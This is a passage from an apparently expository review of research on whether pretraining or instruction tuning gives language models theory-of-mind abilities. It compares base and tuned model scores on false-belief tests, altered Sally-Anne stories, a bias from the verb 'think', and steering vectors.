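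The two groups of models also answered different prompts. Tuned models got roughly the same instructions and questions as the children. The researchers gave base models sentences to complete, such as "Sally will look for the ball in the". Before asking a base model to explain an answer, they filled in the correct one, whereas a tuned model had to explain its own answer even if it was wrong. For the Imposing Memory test, they added two solved examples about trivial facts.

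These adjustments mostly helped the base models, so their low scores are stronger evidence that they lack the ability. But two of the three points on each Sally-Anne item and Strange Story depended on a written explanation, and base models have had little practice at giving one on request. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the models that did badly on open questions also did badly on closed ones.

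Van Duijn and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 scored low on the Sally-Anne tests when they asked it open questions, although Kosinski had reported about 90% for the same model on similar stories with sentences to complete. They think the different prompts probably explain the gap. If a question format can hide a tuned model's ability, it can also hide a base model's.

The children's scores are also hard to use as a benchmark. They averaged only 0.45 on the first-order test and 0.225 on the second-order one, which is low for seven- and eight-year-olds. They had to read the stories on a screen and type their explanations, and a child who named the right place but gave no reason received a third of the marks. If 86% of them chose the right place, as the six- to nine-year-olds did in Wimmer and Perner's study, that would account for 0.29 of the 0.45, and their explanations would have earned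 only about a quarter of the points available for them. The test therefore partly measured typing and patience. Three base models beat these children on first-order belief, which is a problem for the strong form of the view, but the low benchmark makes this a modest achievement.

So the base models' shortfall on the overall mean must come mainly from the other tests. All four did worse than the children on Imposing Memory, which had the longest prompts, and van Duijn and colleagues suspect that length was part of the problem. They also think that base models should be able to handle the Strange Stories, since books and internet forums are full of irony and misunderstanding, but that the models may not show what they know in the test format, even with adapted prompts.

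### PaLM and Flan-PaLM

A comparison of two Google models avoids several of these difficulties. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM, which Google made by fine-tuning PaLM to follow instructions. Size and pretraining are the same in both. (One of the study's tables calls the base model "PaLM 2", but the parameter count and the cited paper are those of the original PaLM.)

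The researchers wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters, on subjects such as infidelity, a death and competition at work. Every story came with 20 statements to judge true or false. Ten were about mental states, from order 2 to order 6, and ten were about facts, with matching numbers of clauses. Street and colleagues say children normally reach order 2 at four or five, so it corresponds roughly to what other studies call first-order belief.

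As in log-odds scoring, the researchers read off the probability of "true" and "false" as the next word, added up three capitalisations of each, and calculated

P(true) = p("true" tokens) / [p("true" tokens) + p("false" tokens)].

A value above one half counted as "true". Each statement appeared with two prompts and with the options in both orders ("true or false" and "false or true"), for a total of 280 trials on mental states and 280 on facts. The human figures come from 29,259 responses by people in Britain, each to a single statement.

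| Statements | PaLM | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 2 | 64% | 100% | 96% |
| Order 3 | 55% | 95% | 93% |
| Order 4 | 59% | 79% | 82% |
| Order 5 | 61% | 77% | 98% |
| Order 6 | 57% | 71% | 82% |
| All mental states | 59.3% | 84.3% | 90.4% |
| All facts | 59.6% | 93.6% | 97.5% |

The human column is the share of statements that a majority of people judged correctly. It overstates the average person's accuracy, because a statement that only 60% got right counts as a full success.

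Fine-tuning alone raised the score on mental states by 25 percentage points, but this is weak evidence for the view because it raised the score on facts by 34 points (last row). The factual statements required only recall of a story that was still in the prompt. Without fine-tuning, PaLM could not reliably judge whether they were true, so its answers about mental states can hardly measure its theory of mind. Street and colleagues write in their discussion that PaLM did well on the factual statements and poorly on the others, which would point to a specific weakness with mental states, but their own results contradict this.

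PaLM's answers also depended heavily on the order of the options. It answered "true" 73.2% of the time when that option came first and 47.1% when it came second. For Flan-PaLM the difference was less than one percentage point. PaLM seems to have had trouble with the true-or-false format, and neither prompt included solved examples that might have made the task clear. Reading off probabilities means a base model does not have to write an answer, but it does not ensure that the model treats the text as a question. Completing a sentence, as in the 192-passage test, is closer to what a model learns in pretraining.

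Street and colleagues suggest instead that a potential for theory of mind arises somewhere between 175 and 540 billion parameters and that a model needs fine-tuning to realise it. Besides PaLM, two other models did poorly. LaMDA, with 35 billion parameters and no fine-tuning, answered "true" to everything. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a tuned model that they list at 175 billion parameters, scored 52.5% on mental states, no better than chance, so tuning was not enough by itself.

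The proposed range is too high for newer models, since Steele and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a second-order test from 9% to 94%. It is still plausible that a model needs both a good enough base and some tuning, which would explain why tuning did not improve Falcon-7B's score on second-order belief. But Street and colleagues' results don't show whether the "potential" that a base model cannot use is an ability the prompt fails to bring out or only a good starting point for learning the ability during tuning.

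Flan-PaLM is also an awkward fit for the cooperative-communication hypothesis, which Street and colleagues mention with some sympathy. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, says Flan-PaLM was tuned on 1,836 tasks from existing collections, together with written-out chains of reasoning, and lists no training on human preferences. Many of these tasks probably had short, fixed answers, which are good practice for a true-or-false test but have little to do with pleasing a conversation partner.

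### Evidence from implied meanings

Studies of implied meaning can help answer this question because they test models from successive training stages and include examples in the prompt. For example, when Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday and he replies "I have to work", he means no. Understanding him requires inferring his intention, although nobody in the exchange has a false belief.

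Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on 600 exchanges of this sort. For each exchange, they compared the model's probabilities for the same text ending in "which means no" and "which means yes". They repeated the test with six different wordings and also tried adding solved examples to the prompt. People answered correctly 86.2% of the time.

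| Model | Training | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | base | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| text-davinci-001 | instruction-tuned | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| Cohere, 52 billion | base | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Cohere command, 52 billion | instruction-tuned | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | tuned on task collections | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion | tuned on dialogue | 53.4% | 53.3% |

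Five examples reduced the gap between GPT-3 and text-davinci-001 from 14.6 points to 5.8, so a better prompt could supply more than half of the apparent benefit of tuning. Between the two Cohere models, the gap grew. They scored almost the same without examples, but the tuned model was 10.3 points ahead with five. Cohere has not disclosed whether the two models have the same pretraining. If they do, this is better evidence for the view than anything in the Leiden study, because the gap appears only once both models have been shown what the task is.

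The results for BlenderBot and Flan-T5 count against a simple version of the cooperative-communication hypothesis. BlenderBot was trained on conversation but performed barely above chance, with or without examples in the prompt. Flan-T5, whose developers used one instruction for each dataset, did no better than the base models. The successful models were trained on a wide variety of instructions, with a new one for each example. Size again complicates the comparison, since BlenderBot has less than a fiftieth of GPT-3's parameters. Ruis and colleagues concluded that pretraining alone had not yet produced this kind of understanding, though the trend with size suggested that it might in much larger models.

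More recent work uses models whose training stages are known. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 models, using the same prompt template for all. Each item gives two replies to the same remark. For example, when asked about the gym on a Friday, one colleague admits to having been lazy lately, and the other replies, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what each speaker intends and why someone might prefer that reply to the other. GPT-4.1 scored the explanations out of ten against reference answers written by GPT-4o and checked by people.

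Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and scores generally rose after SFT and again after DPO, to 8 or more. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the DPO version of OLMo 2 7B to its base version 89% of the time. SFT did not always help, but DPO improved on it even where it didn't. The base version of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 beat the SFT version in 57% of comparisons, and the DPO version beat the SFT version in 92%. Yu and colleagues found the benefits of tuning especially in explanations that identified the speaker's underlying goal.

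The cooperative-communication hypothesis predicts the large effect of preference training. But the test rewards clear and thorough explanations, which preference training improves whether or not the model understands the speaker better. Human ratings of a sample agreed well with GPT-4.1's, but people also like well-written answers, so this agreement doesn't rule out the bias. A base-model score of 6 out of 10 is hard to reconcile with the claim that pretraining supplies none of the ability, but is consistent with the weaker claim that tuning strengthens an ability already there.

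### Predictions for matched pairs

If instruction tuning strengthens the ability itself, a tuned model should beat its base version on false belief tasks even when the scoring method doesn't require either model to write an answer. It should still do better when the prompt makes the task clear to the base model, with solved examples if necessary. The gap between davinci and text-davinci-002 appears without written answers, but the two models may not have had the same pretraining.

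The tuned version should also improve in both the false belief and true belief conditions, since a gain in only one could come from favouring one of the two places. Its advantage should be larger on questions about beliefs than on equally complicated questions about facts, the reverse of what happened with PaLM. If the cooperative-communication hypothesis is right, tuning on dialogue and human preferences should help more than tuning on mathematics or other problems that a program can check.

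## The view that the scores reflect verbal patterns

Critics question the assumption, shared by both earlier views, that a high score means the model works out what characters believe. They suspect that pretraining and post-training both teach word associations that happen to give the right answers on familiar tests. Psychologists have retold the Sally-Anne story for decades, so a model could learn from their writing that when one character leaves and another moves an object, the right answer is the object's original location. A model that relied on this pattern would fail if a small change to the story made that answer wrong.

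### Small changes to familiar stories

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made such changes to Kosinski's first stories and gave the altered stories to the GPT-3.5 model that had done best on the originals. In the original story about Sam and the closed popcorn bag labeled "chocolate", the model correctly gave a 99% probability that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the model still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability.

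The other changes had similar results. In the transfer story, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is out.

| Change to the story | Model's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
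| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | John thinks it is on the basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks it is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the basket | 99% |

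Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine multiplies small numbers correctly but cannot do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply.

The model did answer correctly when the bag was transparent and the sentence to complete was "She loves eating", preferring "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite, and Ullman traced the difference to an extra space in the prompt. This sensitivity suggests that the model's answer did not reflect a stable judgement about Sam's beliefs.

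Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, tested the same kinds of change on a larger scale. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended hints.) GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time on Kosinski's original transfer stories, but 0% of the time when the containers were transparent or the object was on them instead of in them. The older text-davinci-002 scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these two changes. Each kind of change had only roughly a dozen of the 73 transfer stories, but a score of zero is still informative because guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4 must have been consistently applying a rule in stories where the rule was wrong.

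Poor reading comprehension does not explain the errors. Shapira and colleagues also took 30 stories from ToMi, an older collection of computer-generated false belief stories, and rewrote the questions as sentences to complete. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the object's real location correctly every time and its original location 90% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 73% on first-order beliefs and 40% on second-order beliefs.

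All the models tested on the altered stories were tuned, so the results cannot show which phase of training caused the errors. Shapira and colleagues suggest a possible cause in each phase. People seldom write down what is obvious, such as that a character who sees popcorn believes it is popcorn, so pretraining may lead models to favour surprising continuations. Post-training rewards helpful answers to sincere requests, which may lead a model to treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, including a label that Sam cannot read. If so, post-training makes models worse at some of these stories while making them better at conversation.

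### What the changes demand

Models may also answer altered stories wrongly for reasons unrelated to beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) looked for the step at which models go wrong in the transparent-container stories. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She is delighted, and the model must say which of the two she loves eating. The researchers added a few words at a time to 14 such stories and collected 20 answers to each version.

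| Version of the story | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| It is transparent, and anyone can see inside | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's main failure was not inferring that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise its contents. Once the text included that step, the model used it to work out what Anna wanted. GPT-3.5 also improved, but only to 54%.

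This weakens the claim that GPT-4 was only matching a familiar story, because the familiar pattern would still give "jam" in the last version. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, go further and attribute many of the errors to a poor grasp of the physical world, since a model trained on text has never seen a transparent bag. The second row of the table counts against this explanation, because spelling out what "transparent" means did not help. GPT-4 instead failed to infer that someone who looks at the bag knows what is in it. That inference is arguably part of theory of mind itself, as false belief tasks also depend on the link between what people see and what they believe.

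James Strachan and colleagues later found that people also did worse on the altered stories than on the originals, although Ullman had assumed that the changes were trivial for anyone with a theory of mind. The models still scored significantly lower than people.

### Models from 2025 and after

The 0% and 20% scores are from 2023 models. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote a new story for each of Ullman's changes, because newer models may have seen the published ones in training. They gave these stories and the Leiden tests to reasoning-tuned models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude. These models were consistently more robust to changes in the wording and the story. De Haan and colleagues think the models find the correct solution more reliably, but doubt that the models have a fundamentally new way of reasoning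 about minds.

Other recent results are mixed. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) cites near-perfect scores on several older collections of formulaic stories when models reason step by step. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) gave models and people false belief tasks that require planning and action. The differences it reports imply pass rates of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

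The best models therefore no longer fail whenever somebody changes a detail of a story. Their success could come from better reasoning about beliefs or from training on a wider range of stories, including published examples of earlier failures. The developers have not released base versions of GPT-5 or Claude, so these results can't show what pretraining contributed.

### The verb "think"

The best current evidence for verbal patterns comes from open models' results on the 192-passage test. Models do better on false belief stories and worse on true belief stories when the final sentence contains the explicit cue "Sean thinks the book is in the" instead of the implicit cue "Sean goes to get the book from the". For example, the explicit cue raises the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model's accuracy from 54% to 94% on false belief stories and lowers it from 90% to 19% on true belief stories.

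Kouwenhoven and colleagues estimated the effect across their 17 models. They used the log-odds of a correct answer, log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability of being right. (This differs from the log-odds between the two places that serve to score a single passage.) If E is the change in this quantity when the implicit cue replaces the explicit one, their estimate is

E(true belief) − E(false belief) = 2.07,

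with a 95% credible interval of 1.70 to 2.46. In terms of odds, this is a factor of about eight.

The simplest explanation is that "thinks" makes the object's starting place a more likely answer whether or not Sean saw the move. That answer is right if he missed the move and wrong if he saw it. If the effect is equally strong in both conditions, each accounts for half of the 2.07, and "thinks" multiplies the odds of naming the starting place by e^1.04, or about 2.8.

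Ordinary usage could teach a model this bias. Someone who is sure that Bo went to the store will usually say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that the speaker is unsure or believes Alex is wrong. Linguists call this weak suggestion an anti-presupposition. It arises because "think" is a non-factive verb, which doesn't imply that what follows is true.

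Suppose, hypothetically, that people report 100 beliefs, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. They use "thinks" for 20 of the true beliefs and 18 of the false ones. Then 18 of the 38 sentences with "thinks", or 47%, report a false belief, compared with 20% of all the beliefs. A model trained to predict such text should therefore assign a higher probability to a false belief after "thinks".

Trott and colleagues point out that a model can learn this association only if it also has some information about whether the reported belief is true. To complete "Sean thinks the book is in the" with a place where the book is not, the model must track where the book is. The bias therefore requires more than a link between two words, but it does not require a record of what Sean saw.

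In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' sample, larger models were more accurate on false belief stories but less accurate on true belief stories. The verb's effect was about equally strong at all sizes in that sample, but it grew with size among the 41 models that Trott and colleagues tested. Some of the improvement on false belief tasks credited to scale may therefore come from a stronger tendency to answer as if characters are wrong. The verb effect already appears during pretraining, and post-training changes its strength.

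### Steering a model with a "think" vector

Kouwenhoven and colleagues next tried to reproduce the effect inside a model without changing the text. They chose the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct because its answers depended so strongly on the cue. The model processes a passage in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state. The researchers took pairs of passages that were the same except for the cue and recorded the hidden state h at the last token before the gap. They then computed the difference,

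v = h(explicit passage) − h(implicit passage),

which they call the think vector. For each scenario they used a vector computed only from the other 11, so it could not contain information about that scenario's own objects and places.

While the model processed a passage, they replaced the hidden state at a given layer with

h + λv,

where λ = 1 adds the vector and λ = −1 subtracts it. They tried layers 8 to 16, and the effects were clearest at layers 10 to 12.

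| Passage | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, implicit cue | accuracy rises | accuracy falls |
| False belief, explicit cue | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |
| True belief, implicit cue | accuracy falls | accuracy rises |
| True belief, explicit cue | little effect | accuracy rises |

Adding the vector to a passage with the implicit cue changed the answers in the same direction as writing "thinks", and subtracting it from a passage with the explicit cue undid the verb's effect. However, accuracy fell when the researchers added the vector to false belief passages that already contained "thinks", the only result that doesn't fit. Accuracy on those passages was already close to its maximum, and the researchers suggest the redundant addition disrupted the model.

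The paired passages showed that changing the cue changes the answers. Steering supports the more specific causal claim that a difference in the hidden states at these layers is enough to produce that change, even when the words stay the same.

It is less certain what the vector represents. The phrases "thinks the book is in the" and "goes to get the book from the" differ in more than the verb's suggestion of error. One describes a belief and the other an action, and they use different prepositions. Kouwenhoven and colleagues leave two useful checks to future work. One is to try other verbs, such as "believe" and "assume". The other is to ask factual questions while steering. If the vector also changed the answer to "Where is the book now?", it would be pushing the model toward the starting place in general. The experiment also covers only one model, a tuned one.

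### People show the same bias

The strongest reply to this evidence is that "thinks" affects people in the same way. Trott and colleagues went back to the answers of the 613 people who took the original test, and found that they too named the starting place more often after "thinks". The effect can be separated from belief reasoning with a simple equation:

log-odds of naming the starting place = a + b × (the cue is "thinks") + c × (the character missed the move).

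In the equation, a is a general preference for one place, b is the bias from the verb, and c is sensitivity to what the character knows. The published coefficient for people is −1.02. It is negative because it measures the change from "thinks" to the action, so it corresponds to b = 1.02. The human coefficient is at the 49th percentile of the 41 models, whose median was −1.08. If a bias of this size ruled out belief reasoning, it would rule it out in people too.

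Only 14 of the 41 models were reliably sensitive to whether the character had seen the move, and the effect was considerably larger in people than in any model. People's answers also showed a large bias, so a large bias does not rule out high sensitivity to what the character knows. The case that models rely on verbal patterns should therefore rest on their low sensitivity, not on their bias.

### What a valid test would have to show

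Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "having" theory of mind: giving the same answers as people, or reaching those answers by the same kind of computation. They compare the problem to the mirror test. An animal or child with a red dot on its forehead passes the test by touching its own forehead after seeing its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test might still be a good one for children.

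Hu and colleagues want tests that identify the computation a model uses, which requires ruling out two kinds of misleading result. First, a model can answer correctly without reasoning about beliefs, for example if it says that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. Developers may also train a model on published failures, which raises its score without making its method more general. Second, a model can fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind, if the story requires physical knowledge or has misleading wording. In one of Shapira and colleagues' stories, a hard drive full of audio files is "confusingly" labeled "video files". The boss tells a new engineer to ignore the label, but the word "confusingly" has already led the reader to expect that somebody will be confused.

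They therefore recommend adding control questions for each extra demand that a story makes, and comparing models with people's measured scores instead of assuming that people are always right. They also recommend using open models that stay fixed after release. A good test would vary what a character sees, wants and believes, and check whether a model applies the same principle in new situations. The 192-passage test meets several of these conditions, but with 12 scenarios and one basic plot, it provides little evidence about new situations.

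Showing that a model uses the same computation as people is harder, because psychologists disagree about how people attribute beliefs. People may reason from a theory of how minds work, or imagine themselves in the other person's place. They may also link visible features directly to mental states, which would also be a kind of shortcut. To decide between pretraining and post-training, a weaker standard is enough: a model's answers should depend on what the character could know, regardless of the wording and plot.

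Hu and colleagues also suggest training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe". This would directly test whether the bias comes from how people use "think". If it does, a model that had never seen the verb in such contexts should not show the bias. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose a similar experiment that leaves out stories in the Sally-Anne format.

### How tuning should change the errors

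If the scores reflect verbal patterns, tuning should mostly change a and b in the equation above and leave c about the same. Errors would then shift between false belief and true belief stories. For example, a model that was right 60% of the time on both might rise to 80% on false belief stories and fall to 40% on true belief stories. A study that used only false belief stories would report a large gain.

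Tuning could also raise average accuracy by removing a base model's strong preference for one place, without making the model more sensitive to what the character saw. If tuning improves belief reasoning, c should grow whichever cue the final sentence contains, and the improvement should carry over to verbs and plots that are rare in the training data.

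## Base and tuned versions of the same model compared

If tuning improves belief reasoning, a tuned model should beat its base version when both read the same passages and are scored the same way. For their GPT-3 study, Trott and colleagues tested a base model and one that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions at each size OpenAI then offered, from ada, with about 350 million parameters, to davinci, with about 175 billion. The largest pair was davinci and text-davinci-002.

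The tuned version did better at the largest size but not at the smallest. Text-davinci-002 beat davinci by thirteen points. Text-ada-001, the smallest tuned model, had the lowest score, so base ada must have done at least as well. Scores at the bottom of the range were no better than chance. Tuning also brought no clear benefit on second-order belief for Falcon-7B, the small pair in the Leiden study, so a model may need to reach a certain size before tuning helps much.

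The gap at the largest size may exaggerate the effect of instruction tuning. OpenAI may have changed the pretraining as well, and the scoring probably put davinci at a disadvantage. For this comparison, Trott and colleagues took each model's most probable next word and counted anything other than the correct location as an error. A base model that continued "Sean goes to get the book from the" with "kitchen" was marked wrong, even if it gave the box a higher probability than the basket. Text-davinci-002 scored only about one percentage point lower this way than with log-odds scoring, but davinci could have lost more.

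### Forty-one models with the same scoring

For the 2026 study, Trott and colleagues used log-odds scoring throughout and gave base and tuned models identical text. To test whether a model was sensitive to the character's knowledge, they fitted two regressions to its 192 log-odds. Both included the cue and the order in which the passage mentions the two places, but only one included whether the character saw the move. They then measured how much better that one fitted:

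χ² = 2 × (log-likelihood with the character's knowledge − log-likelihood without it).

A single test is significant at the 5% level if its value exceeds 3.84. With 41 tests, about two models would pass by chance even if none were sensitive, so the researchers applied a correction that raises the threshold to roughly 10. Fourteen models passed, with values from 11.9 to 21.4, and the log-odds shifted in the right direction for all of them. In a joint analysis of all 41 models, the log-odds of the starting place were 1.5 lower on average when the character had seen the move, which means the odds fell by a factor of about 4.5.

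Accuracy on this test has a simple relation to the size of that shift. The starting place is right for half of the passages and wrong for the other half, so accuracy is

½ × [P(start | missed the move) + 1 − P(start | saw the move)],

where P(start) is the share of passages for which a model favours the starting place. Rearranging gives

P(start | missed) − P(start | saw) = 2 × accuracy − 1.

| | Accuracy | Difference in naming the starting place |
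|---|---|---|
| Average of the 41 models | 56.4% | 13 points |
| Best models | 74.5% | 49 points |
| People | 82.7% | 65 points |

The average model's choices depended only slightly on what the character knew. The base and tuned versions of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored highest. This model, at least, could already score in the mid-seventies before post-training began. However, the released base version had gone through mid-training, so it had already seen some instructions with answers.

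Trott and colleagues then asked which properties of a model predict its accuracy. They fitted

accuracy = a + b₁ log(parameters) + b₂ log(training tokens) + b₃ (1 if tuned, 0 if base),

with one data point for each of the 41 models. The three properties together explained 44% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.44). Only the number of parameters had a significant coefficient: a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 percentage points higher. Instruction tuning was not significant. The result was the same when they predicted how closely a model's log-odds matched people's answers to each passage. Size mattered, and tuning made no significant difference, although the closest match came from a tuned version of OLMo 2 13B.

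The simple averages favour tuned models. The 21 tuned models averaged 59.4%, which implies about 53.3% for the 20 base models. But the Pythia models are all in the base group, and Rivière, Jones and Trott found that they score at chance whatever their size. As a hypothetical example, if eight of the 20 base models were Pythia models scoring 50%, the others would average 55.4%, and the gap would shrink from six points to four. However, the tuned models scored two or three points lower on the unfinished sentences than on direct questions in chat format. The data are therefore compatible with tuning adding a few points.

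The effect of tuning varied by model in the supplementary test of seven larger models. All seven were sensitive to the character's knowledge, including the base versions of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, though the correction is milder for seven tests, so a weaker effect could qualify. The tuned Llama 3 70B had the highest score, 73.4%, and the tuned Mixtral had the lowest, 57.8%. Tuned Llama 3 therefore scored at least as high as its base version, while tuned Mixtral scored no higher than its base version.

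### Seventeen models, one answer at a time

Kouwenhoven and colleagues used the same passages but a sample of models better suited to the question, because every family in it has both base and tuned versions. They used a regression to predict whether each answer was correct, rather than averaging each model's answers. The predictors were the model's size, its version (base, instruct or reasoning), the belief condition, the cue, and all their interactions.

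Relative to the base version, instruction tuning raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.33, with a 95% credible interval of 0.07 to 0.57, and reasoning tuning raised them by 0.74. To turn an effect β into a percentage, one adds it to the log-odds of the starting accuracy p and converts back:

new accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(log[p / (1 − p)] + β)).

If accuracy starts at 50%, where the log-odds are zero, the two effects raise it to 58% and 68%. The same coefficients add fewer percentage points when accuracy is already high. From 90%, they raise it to about 93% and 95%.

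But the effects of tuning varied considerably by condition (interaction terms in parentheses). Instruction tuning partly offset the difficulty of false belief stories with the implicit cue (+0.37). Reasoning tuning increased that difficulty (−1.09) and lowered accuracy in the true belief condition (−0.93).

How these numbers combine depends on whether the main effects of tuning, 0.33 and 0.74, apply to all conditions. In a regression with interactions, they may apply to only one reference combination of conditions. With the default settings of the software that Kouwenhoven and colleagues used, that would be false belief stories with the explicit cue. They present the two effects as general improvements, but their estimate for the implicit cue suggests the narrower reading. Its main effect is −1.11, which would mean the cue made the stories harder overall if it applied to all conditions. Yet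 at the end of pretraining, the four OLMo 2 models averaged 64% with the implicit cue and 59% with the explicit one. The implicit cue is harder only in the false belief condition, which is what the −1.11 would describe if that condition were the reference.

On this reading, the effects relative to the base version add up as follows.

| Tuning | Kind of story | Change in log-odds | Accuracy from a 50% start |
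|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | False belief, explicit cue | +0.33 | 58% |
| Instruction | False belief, implicit cue | 0.33 + 0.37 = +0.70 | 67% |
| Reasoning | False belief, explicit cue | +0.74 | 68% |
| Reasoning | False belief, implicit cue | 0.74 − 1.09 = −0.35 | 41% |
| Reasoning | True belief, explicit cue | 0.74 − 0.93 = −0.19 | 45% |

Reasoning tuning helps only where "thinks" already favours the right answer, and slightly hurts in the other two cases. That looks more like a stronger bias from the wording than better reasoning about beliefs. But the estimate comes from only two model families, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, with two sizes each. It also covers only the models' first guess. De Haan and colleagues, however, found that reasoning-tuned models were more robust than earlier ones when they could reason before answering.

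The result for instruction tuning better supports the view that tuning strengthens the ability. The gain is largest on false belief stories with the implicit cue, where the model must predict, without help from the word "thinks", that Sean will go to a place where the book no longer is. Rivière and colleagues consider this condition the most diagnostic of reasoning about minds, and they also saw a marked improvement there in the tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B. A stronger association between "thinks" and error cannot explain the improvement. A general shift toward answering with the book's starting place could, but it would also lower scores on true belief stories.

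### Why the two studies seem to disagree

One study found no significant effect of instruction tuning, and the other found a reliable one. One difference is that Trott and colleagues tried to predict accuracy over all 192 passages, so a gain on one kind of story can cancel a loss on another. For example, the three results for reasoning tuning in the table above average only 51%. If the headline figures of Kouwenhoven and colleagues apply to one kind of story, they could be correct even if overall accuracy did not change.

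The number of data points matters too. A regression on 41 models can easily miss a modest effect. Suppose that models alike in size, training data and tuning still differ in accuracy with a standard deviation of 6 points (an invented but plausible figure). The standard error of the difference between 21 tuned and 20 base models is then

6 × √(1/21 + 1/20) ≈ 1.9 points.

A non-significant coefficient here is consistent with either a small benefit from tuning or none. The observed difference would have to reach nearly 4 points to be significant, and if tuning really added 3 points, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in three. Separating the effect of tuning from that of training data was also harder in the actual regression, because the Pythia models are all base models and were trained on about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2.

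Predicting each answer separately gives thousands of data points, which makes small effects easier to detect but can also make them look more certain than they are. The regression of Kouwenhoven and colleagues includes a separate baseline accuracy for each family but only one effect of tuning for all of them. The results for Llama 3 and Mixtral suggest that the effect differs between families. Baseline accuracy varied between families by about 0.34 in log-odds. If the effect of tuning varied by as much across the seven model generations in their list, the interval for instruction tuning would stretch from just below zero to about 0.7, which would still favour a benefit, but less decisively.

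The two studies' samples share little beyond OLMo 2 and the Llama 3 generation. Trott and colleagues included Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues used their successors, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, along with OLMo 3 and K2-V2. Developers changed their tuning methods between these generations, so the average effect of tuning may have changed too.

The two studies are consistent with instruction tuning adding a few points to theory-of-mind scores on average, with more of the gain on false belief stories that use the implicit cue. Neither study supports a large general improvement.

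### What a comparison within pairs would add

Both regressions compare groups of models after adjusting for a few of their properties. A within-pair comparison would instead subtract each base model's score from its tuned version's score and test whether the differences are reliably above zero. This would control for everything the two versions share, such as size, pretraining text and tokeniser.

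The gain in precision depends on how similar the versions of a model are. If accuracy has a standard deviation s and the scores of base and tuned versions correlate at r, the standard error of the average difference over n pairs is

s × √(2(1 − r)/n).

With s = 6 points, r = 0.8 and 15 pairs (again invented figures), the standard error is about 1 point, half that in the earlier example. The same study would then detect a true gain of 3 points about four times in five. A correlation that high is plausible, because Trott and colleagues found that models from the same family give very similar patterns of log-odds across the passages.

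A good test would also separate better use of the character's knowledge from a changed preference for one place. For each pair, the researchers could fit

log-odds = (the usual terms for cue and order) + c × (missed the move) + d × (tuned) + e × (tuned and missed the move).

Here c is the base model's sensitivity, d is a change in its general preference for the starting place, and e is the change in sensitivity after tuning. If tuning improves belief reasoning, e should be positive in most pairs and with both cues. Accuracy should also rise, because tuning can inflate e just by making all of a model's probabilities more extreme.

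Nobody appears to have published a pair-by-pair test of base and tuned models on the 192-passage stories, although both teams already have the data for it. Rivière and colleagues come closest, since they follow the same OLMo 2 models through tuning, but they describe the change from a chart without testing it pair by pair.

### Pairs that predict people's choices in games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models from 23 families on a related task. (This is Eilam Shapira, not Natalie Shapira, who led the tests of altered stories.) The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value every round, and the other player accepts or refuses.

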